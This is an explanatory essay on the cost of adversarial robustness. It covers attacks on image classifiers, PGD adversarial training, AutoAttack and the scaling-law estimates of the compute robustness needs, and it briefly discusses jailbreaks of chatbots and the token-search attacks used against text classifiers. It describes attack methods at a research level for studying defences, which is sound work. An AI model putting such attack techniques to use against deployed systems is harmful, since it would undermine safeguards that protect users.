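# Why adversarial robustness has not scaled economically

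## What is adversarial robustness, and what would count as scaling it economically?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to give correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It differs from ordinary accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on inputs nobody has tampered with. A classifier may label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly, then get nearly all of them wrong after an attacker alters them slightly. The problem arises wherever someone benefits from a model's mistakes, as with spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and, more recently, chatbots that are supposed to refuse dangerous requests.

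Over the past decade, larger models, more data and more computation have made machine learning far more capable. Whether the same spending also improves robustness, and at what cost, is a separate question that requires some definitions.

### Adversarial examples in images and text

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, in a way meant to leave the correct answer the same. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

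The pattern looks like static, but the researchers had computed it from the network itself. A model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on much smaller changes computed to fool it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

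Text classifiers can be attacked too. Suppose a language model sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a spammer appends a few meaningless tokens (the words and word fragments such models process) that make the model label a spam message "legitimate". *Does robustness improve with scale?* notes that a message attacked this way is still spam, so the correct answer hasn't changed. The spammer finds the tokens by search, and a common method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the model's internals to propose replacements for each token and keeps the ones that help. The search is clumsier than with images because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can.

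### What the attacker may do, and how to keep score

No model can resist an attacker who can do anything. For example, an attacker who can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon will get the label "gibbon", which is correct for the new image. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what they know and what resources they can use.

For images, the attacker is usually limited to an L-infinity perturbation, which changes no pixel value by more than a fixed amount, typically 8/255. Image files store brightness in each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every number in the image by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, the usual test set, consists of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 3,072 numbers with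 up to 17 permitted settings each, so the count of permitted versions of a single photograph can run to nearly 3,800 digits. The versions differ little to the eye, but there are far too many to check one by one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define white-box access as full access to a network's architecture and weights and to any defence around it, except the random numbers the defence draws at test time. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to either probe the model with queries or build attacks against a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, show how much this knowledge helps an attacker. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attack computed from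 its own weights cut that to 50.0%. The same attack cut it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy without the hardening.

These percentages are robust accuracies. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under *every* permitted perturbation. Since nobody can try them all, researchers run the best attack they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, which better attacks can only lower for a given model.

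Researchers working on language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs, or of attempts, on which the attacker causes the intended failure. The choice between inputs and attempts matters because attackers can retry. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

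### Training against the attacker

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs attacked afresh against that model at each step. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, which must belong to the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ (no pixel value moved by more than 8/255). The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss the most. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem,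 which is to choose the model parameters $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to approximate the inner maximum. It begins from a small random change and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

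The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a nudge would raise the loss. The sign function throws away the size of each entry and keeps only up or down. The attack then moves every pixel value by the same step $\eta$ in its own direction, and the projection pulls back any value that has strayed outside the limit. Take a pixel with an original value of 120 that earlier steps have raised to 127. If the gradient points up and the step is 2, the new value would be 129, nine above the original; the projection cuts it to 128. (Despite the name, the procedure climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

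After a few such steps, the training program updates $\theta$ as usual, using the attacked image instead of the clean one. Mądry and colleagues justify the swap with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth enough to satisfy the theorem, and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the better justification is that the loss on attacked images falls during training.

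Adversarial training is expensive because every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and new attacks must be generated as the network changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. This increase applies even without a larger model or more data.

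### How the tests caught up with the defences

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013, when they made AlexNet, an image classifier, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. They also found that examples computed for one network often fooled others with different designs or training data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step attack fast enough to use throughout training. Training with it cut their network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against that same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way against larger perturbations had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. Training against PGD itself gave 45.8% accuracy under their hardest white-box test, and they concluded that secure networks were "within reach".

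Many other defences followed, but most were later broken. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and found that seven worked by depriving PGD of a useful gradient to follow. Images that fooled the model still existed, and an attacker could find them by searching differently. The team defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested against attacks meant to be tailored to them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number of published defences that have been broken at over 50.

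Croce and Hein (2020) responded to these failures with AutoAttack, now the standard test, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random by querying the model. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters, since one defended CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under one PGD variant and 0.00% under the other. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than ten points lower for 13. Mądry's network scored 44.04%, only three points below its reported figure. Adversarial training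 was one of the few defenses to hold up under these attacks, so studies of the cost of robustness mostly focus on it.

AutoAttack has not settled how to test robustness. Croce and Hein, who developed it, offer it as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate an attack designed for a particular defence.

### Why start with such a simple adversary?

Limiting an attacker to changing pixels by 3% is unrealistic, since real attackers put stickers on road signs or rewrite their emails. The limit is still useful because it makes the problem explicit. The permitted changes form a definite set, wrong labels are easy to identify, and a program can use gradients to search for the worst case without human ingenuity. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that language models lack these advantages. Attackers may type anything, "harmful" output has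 no formal definition, and people have often found stronger attacks than any automatic method.

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary for image systems because an attacker with more freedom can still make a small pixel change, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against that attacker. Current models do fail against small changes. By 2024 the best classifiers got nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, while the best robust accuracy, from Bartoldson and colleagues, was 74%.

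The inference from images to language is weaker. Rando and colleagues argue that a field which cannot solve carefully scoped problems has "little hope" with the fuzzier ones. This is an argument from experience rather than a deduction, since a text-only chatbot does not process perturbed images. They also report the opposing view that preventing a jailbreak (an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse) might be easier than making a classifier robust. A classifier must label every image correctly, whereas a chatbot need only avoid producing certain things, such as instructions for explosives, in any context. They reply that an attacker can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, which makes the prohibition hard to define, let alone enforce.

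Another reason for caution about the benchmark is that its attacker can make only limited changes to the input but knows a great deal about the model. A company that keeps its weights secret faces attackers who know less and are perhaps more inventive, so a bad white-box score does not determine how its system will do against them. Failure on the simple problem is good evidence that no general solution exists yet, but we have to test a particular deployed system to learn how much that failure predicts about it.

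### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. The most widely used form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the work behind the language model Chinchilla:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is a trained model's predicted loss on unseen data, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training data. The first fraction is the loss added by having a finite model, and it shrinks as the model grows. The second is the loss added by having finite data. $A$ and $B$ scale these two terms. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which the law predicts will remain however large the model and dataset become.

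The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much compute an improvement takes. If $\alpha$ is 1/3, halving the model-size penalty takes eight times as many parameters. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. The same holds for data and $\beta$, and because training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), the two factors multiply. In practice the fitted exponents are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that growing model and data together then takes the least compute. Halving the loss above $E$ this way takes 64 times the compute when both exponents are 1/3, and about a million times when both are 0.1.

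Bartoldson and colleagues applied this formula to robustness, using a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images and adding terms for the quality of the training data. The idea is sound, but such formulas are fitted to runs someone could afford and then extended to runs nobody has made. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions for ordinary language models got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. An estimate of what robustness would cost many orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

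### Three questions inside "does robustness scale?"

Robustness can improve with spending without scaling economically, since even a gain of one point for each tenfold increase in spending would count as improvement. People who ask whether robustness scales may only want to know whether it improves with spending, and on CIFAR-10 it has. Debenedetti and colleagues trace the best robust accuracy from Mądry's 44% to 71% about six years later, and observe that the top models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

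Scaling economically can also mean that defenders can afford the level of robustness they need. That depends as much on how the model is used as on how cost rises with robustness. If an attacker gets a hundred independent attempts, the defender must reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01% to hold the attacker's overall chance of success to 1%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, which is more compute than anyone can afford.

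They may also want to know who gains when both sides spend more, which *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines for language models. Suppose the defender multiplies training compute by ten and the attack success rate drops. The defender gains if the attacker must multiply his own compute by more than ten to restore the old rate. If a smaller increase is enough, the attacker gains, even if the new model resists last year's attack well. Starting costs also matter, because the defender pays for a whole model, while the attacker pays to search for one bad input, which he may be able to reuse against other models. The attacker's costs can therefore grow in proportion to the defender's and still be trivial for years.

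Robustness scales economically if defenders can afford the level of protection they need and attackers cannot undo it for less than the defenders spent. Improving with spending is not enough. A cheap filter fails the second condition if a cheaper rewording gets past it. A training method that greatly raises attackers' costs still fails the first if the required protection would take more computation than exists.

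## How much compute does robustness cost on the simplest image benchmark?

For most systems, the cost of reaching a given level of robustness is unknown. CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit is an exception because two teams have fitted scaling laws to it, Debenedetti and colleagues in 2023 and Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but their methods differ considerably. Both teams found that more compute helps but will not solve the problem alone. The second study also gives enough detail to calculate a price.

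### A line that barely rises

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. All were WideResNets, a family of convolutional image networks that come in various depths and widths and that dominate this benchmark. The team varied most of the things practitioners vary: network size (36 to 266 million parameters), the loss function, the activation function, the number of PGD steps in each training attack (one to ten), the length of training (100 or 400 passes through the data), and whether a million synthetic images joined the real ones. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. The team then divided this range into 19 bands, kept the run with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve through the winners:

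$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

At this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would move to 61.4%. A hundredfold increase, the whole span of the experiment, would take it to 62.8%. The electricity bill had an exponent of 0.95, so it grew about ninefold for every tenfold increase in compute.

This formula is better evidence about the range the team tested, where compute made little difference, than about what happens beyond it. Extrapolating gives an absurd result, in which going from 60% to 90% would take $1.5^{100}$ times the compute, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. That factor is also very uncertain, because the published exponent has only two decimal places. If the true value is 0.015, the factor is about $10^{12}$, and if it is 0.005, the factor is about $10^{35}$. The fit is loose too, with an R² of 0.76,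 so the line accounts for about three quarters of the variation among at most 19 points. The formula also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

Other factors made more difference than compute. The team trained a second model to predict a recipe's robust accuracy from its settings, and the settings that helped most were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Without synthetic images, results varied widely with the choice of loss and with whether the recipe averaged the network's weights over time. Adding them reduced this variation and made network size matter more. Accuracy also rose faster with compute in the runs that had the extra images, though the team gives no separate exponent for those runs. The exponent of 0.01 therefore probably reflects, in part, the effect of increasing compute without increasing data. No run trained on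 more than about a million distinct images.

One of the 320 runs copied a recipe that Sven Gowal and colleagues had published in 2021, with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and the released code, checked it carefully, and got 59.92%. By their own formula, closing that 3.7-point gap would take nearly 400 times as much compute. Some unrecorded detail of the setup therefore affected accuracy more than the experiment's entire hundredfold range of compute did. They had the resources for only one run per configuration, so their results have no error bars.

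### Why one training step costs nine

Bartoldson and colleagues reach their ninefold estimate by counting forward passes, which are single runs of the network from image to answer. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change.

The adversarial step uses ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary error on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

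| Part of one adversarial training step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image | 20 |
| Clean image, to give the attack its reference answer | 1 |
| Clean and attacked images again, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Each backward pass inside the attack takes only about as much compute as a forward pass, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not the weights. Even so, the attack accounts for 21 of the 27 passes. Cutting it to a single PGD step would reduce the total to nine, but training against weak attacks left earlier networks with no resistance to strong ones.

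Training an ordinary language model takes about $6ND$ FLOPs. For these robust classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues measured $7822ND$, about 1,300 times as much for the same $N$ and $D$. Only a factor of nine comes from robustness. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and because $D$ counts whole images here but single tokens for a language model.

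### Putting image quality into the law

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, far too few for large-scale adversarial training, so the leading recipes add synthetic images made by image generators. Generators differ in quality, and a scaling law that ignores this will mix up the effects of more data and better data. Bartoldson and colleagues included data quality in their scaling law. Across 238 training runs totaling more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs, they varied network size from 6 to 316 million parameters and the number of synthetic images from 5 to 100 million, and they tried seven generator settings. With minor exceptions, the runs used to fit the law used each image only once, so that the fit would measure the value of a new image.

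They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and zero means no measurable difference. Their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Writing $F$ for this distance, their main law is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

With perfect images, $F$ is zero, both brackets equal one, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form. The fitted $\epsilon$ is 0.16, so worse images raise the floor that remains even with unlimited compute. At the best available quality, $F = 1.65$, the floor is 0.56 instead of 0.48. The fitted $\zeta$ is −0.28, so the middle term shrinks as quality drops, and adding more images helps less.

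The team fitted the five basic constants to 40 runs on the best generator's images and the two quality constants to runs on three other image sets. The formula then predicted the losses on two further sets that were not used in the fitting. It failed on the worst images, for which the team needed a more complicated version. They converted a loss $L$ to an accuracy with the line $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, which fitted their runs with an R² of 0.98. This is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

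The law showed that the previous record holders had used their compute inefficiently. For good images, the most efficient approach is to scale the network and the data at about the same rate, and earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same compute as the previous record network in the comparison, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. The team then trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic ones. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

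### Working out the price of a point

Anyone can redo the forecast with the published constants. For ideal synthetic data (an unlimited supply with an FID of zero), these constants are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$.

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above $E$. When network and data grow together in the most compute-efficient proportion, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta) = -0.117$. Ten times the compute therefore reduces it by about 24%, and halving it takes $2^{1/0.117}$, or about 370, times the compute.

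With a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the best split is a network of about 112 million parameters and 1.1 billion images. The size term is 0.078 and the data term is 0.082, so the reducible loss is 0.160 and the total loss is 0.640. On the straight line, that corresponds to 77.8% accuracy. At $10^{30}$ FLOPs, a billion times more compute, the reducible loss is 0.014, the total loss is 0.494 and the accuracy is 88.7%. With infinite compute, the loss would be 0.48 and the accuracy 89.8%.

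The $10^{30}$ figure is Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of the compute needed for human-level performance, which they put at about 90% after a small study in which people classified attacked images. According to the formula, that run would train a network of 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. The figure excludes the compute needed to make the images.

Bartoldson and colleagues equate the run to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is 75 million GPU-years, or some 660 billion GPU-hours. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at 2.74 dollars an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price that week was 3.53 dollars. The run would cost about 1.8 trillion dollars at the lower price and 2.3 trillion at the higher one. Both totals assume that every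 chip continuously performs some 420 trillion operations per second, which real training runs do not manage, though lower-precision arithmetic might make up some of the shortfall. Renting 660 billion GPU-hours would also raise the price.

The next table applies the same price of $2.74 per hour to smaller budgets. The last column replaces ideal images with images from the team's best generator.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Rental cost (US dollars) | Predicted robust accuracy, ideal images | Predicted robust accuracy, best available images |
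|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 1,800 | 78% | 73% |
| $10^{22}$ | 18,000 | 81% | 76% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.8 million | 84% | 79% |
| $10^{26}$ | 180 million | 87% | 81% |
| $10^{28}$ | 18 billion | 88% | 82% |
| $10^{30}$ | 1.8 trillion | 89% | 83% |
| No limit | No limit | 90% | 84% |

The top run in the table, at 73.71%, took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or around 2,600 dollars of chip time at these rates. Even if real inefficiencies tripled that, a university group could afford it, but further spending brings poor returns.

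*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes. The $10^{30}$ run, which trains a classifier to sort thumbnails into ten classes, would therefore use at least as much compute as training a typical frontier language model ten thousand times. With a budget of $10^{26}$, the classifier would still be wrong on about one attacked image in eight with ideal images, and on nearly one in five with the images that exist.

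### Slope, starting cost and ceiling

Three factors raise the compute needed for robustness: each step takes nine times as much compute, the loss falls slowly, and there is the ceiling. They contribute very unequally to the total.

The ninefold cost of adversarial steps is the smallest of these factors. If adversarial steps cost the same as ordinary ones, every price in the table would drop by a factor of nine, but the last run would still cost 200 billion dollars.

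Loss falls more slowly with compute here than it does for language models, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The Chinchilla study fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which imply that ten times the compute removes about 30% of a language model's reducible loss, compared with 24% here. Halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute, compared with 370 here. (Later fits to the same runs put both exponents near 0.35, which lowers the 90 to about 50.) The two losses measure different things, so only the proportions are comparable. A robust classifier that started from the same point at $10^{21}$ FLOPs but improved at the Chinchilla rate would reach 88.7% at about $8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOPs, for 14 billion dollars. That is roughly a hundredth of the compute needed at the actual rate, which is a billion times the starting amount.

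Most of the rest comes from aiming so close to the ceiling. With ideal images, the formula puts the cost at about $5 million for 85%, $21 billion for 88% and $26 trillion for 89%. Going from 88% to 89% costs more than a thousand times as much as reaching 88%. Costs also rise steeply near the floor of any other law of this shape, including the one for language models. But a language model becomes useful long before its loss gets near the floor, so its makers can stop while the returns are still good. A defender who needs an attacker to fail almost every time has to keep going into the range where each added point costs the most.

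The current record model gets about 26 of every 100 attacked images wrong. According to the formula, unlimited compute with the best available images would fix about ten of those errors, and perfect images would fix another six. The last ten would remain regardless of compute or image quality, and they may not reflect a flaw in the model, since people made errors at about the same rate in the human study. By this estimate, scaling can gain less than the gap between 74% and 100% suggests, and those gains would be very expensive.

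### How far can the curve be trusted?

The scaling law is accurate near the data it was fitted to. For the record network's size and number of images, it predicts about 74% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The law was fitted to results from a milder attack, and after adjusting for that, its prediction was about a point too low. The real photographs in the training mix may explain the difference. The record run used roughly seven times the compute of the 79-million-parameter network and scored 2.1 points higher, compared with a predicted gain of about 2.5 points.

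A better test comes from a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that a base-sized transformer reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, and a larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. The second run had five times as many epochs, and each step took a little over three times as long on the same hardware, so it used about 16 times the compute for a gain of 3.7 points. Over a similar range of compute, the WideResNet formula predicts a gain of just under four points. The transformers score somewhat higher for their compute, but their accuracy seems to climb at about the same rate, which suggests that the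 slope is not specific to one architecture. This comparison rests on only two runs, both on CIFAR-10.

The formula has much less support far from the data. The largest run behind the main fit used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so $10^{30}$ is nearly ten orders of magnitude beyond it, and nearly nine beyond the record run. Close to a ceiling, small changes in the fit also greatly change the compute required. The constants above come from a fit that excluded small networks trained on very large datasets, which did worse than the formula predicted. When Bartoldson and colleagues included those runs, the constants hardly changed, with the floor $E$ rising from 0.48 to 0.49, but the compute needed to reach 88.7% grew by a factor of about ten thousand.

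The shape of the curve matters even more. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of law and describe the results as similar, but for one of their better generators, the laws predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The straight line converts those losses to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The 88% comes from a plain power law with no floor. Under that law, a run costing about 18 million dollars would come close to human level with existing images. The most pessimistic law caps accuracy at 87% even with perfect images, so no budget would reach 89%.

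Within the range of the experiments, a gentle power law and a curve that levels off at a floor look much alike. The floor is more plausible because a power law without one eventually predicts a loss of zero, which the straight line relating loss to accuracy converts to an impossible 126% accuracy. The human study also independently suggests a limit near 90%. The estimate of 18 million dollars for human-level robustness is therefore probably far too low. The plausible range runs from tens of millions of dollars to unattainable at any price, and $10^{30}$ FLOPs is one point within it. Forecasts for smaller improvements are more reliable. Under the two laws that have a floor, going from 74% to about 80% with today's images should take between a thousand and ten thousand times the compute of the record run, and one attacked image in five would still fool the classifier.

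Neither study tested other datasets at this scale. Debenedetti and colleagues said they stayed with CIFAR-10 because a single training run on ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, would need far more compute. One of their largest CIFAR-10 runs already took over 16 days on four GPUs. It is unknown whether the exponents would be better or worse on richer images.

### The record in 2026

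RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, still ranks the 73.71% network first in 2026. Progress on it has stopped. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, none dated after 2024.

An entry called MeanSparse takes the same trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scores higher than the unmodified network under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but the added operation also interferes with the gradients an attacker would follow. When evaluators ran an attack that replaces the obstructed gradient with a usable one, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the unmodified network. RobustBench ranks by the best known attack and puts MeanSparse second, while Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and puts it first.

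*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also restricts which models can enter its leaderboard. They must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and run no optimisation while classifying. It excludes other defences because they often just make gradient attacks harder to run. These rules keep the scores meaningful, but they also mean that the leaderboard does not cover every possible defence.

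The large vision transformer from Wu and colleagues is not on the list. Its AutoAttack score of 74.97% is the highest of these apart from MeanSparse's, and it classifies 95.76% of clean images correctly, two percentage points more than the leader. If its robust score counts as the record, the best robust accuracy has risen from 71% to 75% since 2023.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary images. The best undefended classifiers get 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, nearly six points more than the network at the top of the leaderboard. Bunzel found that all 98 defended models together averaged 12 points below the best undefended classifier and 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The compute for training is spent once, but the loss of accuracy applies to every image the system classifies, including those nobody has attacked.

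## How much of the gap is a fault of the benchmark?

The benchmark behind the record network's 73.71% counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label the photograph had before the attack. This is fair only if the attacked image still shows what the label names. Scoring at 8/255 relies on this, but it is false for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid, and print a small photograph of a horse that people no longer see as a horse after AutoAttack has altered it. A network that changes its answer on an invalid image loses the point, even if people would change theirs too. If there are enough of these images, part of the gap between 74% and 100% is a fault of the test.

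### How a small change can alter what people see

Attacks on undefended networks rarely change what people see in an image, but attacks on adversarially trained ones can. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with online workers, who saw animal photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine categories. Changes computed on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. Changes of the same size computed on an adversarially trained network did, and at the largest size about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the changes targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint noise, so an attacker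 has to add features of another animal, which people also see.

The largest changes in that experiment were ten times the size used in training the network. Spread evenly over the image, they would move every pixel value by about 20/255, so they provide little evidence about a limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an anecdote involving changes within that limit. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked photographs and a short list of classes, and most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as his model had. Because the two images were hand-picked, they show that this can happen but not how often.

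Labels can also be flawed before any attack. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) found that people accepted 22% of the networks' answers on attacked ImageNet photographs, often because the picture also contained the object the network named. CIFAR-10 photographs usually show a single object, so this problem probably matters less there.

### Counting the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their research team and GPT-4. Each of these four judges picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unattacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid,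 or 28% of the network's failures. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The others showed no clear object.

The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. The team added the 7,371 images the network had got right, assuming people would get them right too, and estimated human accuracy at 90.46%.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
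|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's and people's scores by about six points each and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This is expected because the network always got those images wrong and people nearly always did too.

### Why the human estimate is weak

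Three people is a very small sample, and all three belonged to the team that had already predicted a limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and put some of the images online as a public quiz.

The estimate also combines errors caused by the attack with errors people make on unattacked images. The judges scored about 25 points higher on the unattacked versions, or near 89%, so they misread roughly 300 of these thumbnails even without an attack. The images were hard to begin with, since the network's failures include the 630 or so that it gets wrong unattacked. About three of the 9.5 points of estimated human error therefore come from small, unclear photographs, and the rest come from the attack. The other 7,371 images add further doubt, because the estimate drops to 88% if people misread even 3% of them.

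More seriously, the attack was designed to fool the network. Attacks computed against one target are usually weaker against another, as Mądry and colleagues' tests showed, and the people faced only this weaker kind. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so human accuracy under a comparable attack is unknown and may be well below 90%.

For these reasons, the human figure's agreement with the scaling law's ceiling, also near 90%, may be a coincidence. The law's ceiling is for an ideal network facing attacks computed on that network, whereas people were shown images tailored to a network that scores 74%. Attacks on a better network would produce different images, probably including more invalid ones. The estimates also vary, which left considerable room for a match. Another law fitted by the same team puts the ceiling at 87%, and counting only the 727 invalid images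 as unavoidable errors would put it at 93%.

### Errors that the benchmark rewards

The judges saw only the network's failures. In some of its 7,371 successes, the attack may have changed what the image shows while the network still gave the original label. The benchmark counts those as correct, so 79.49% could be too high.

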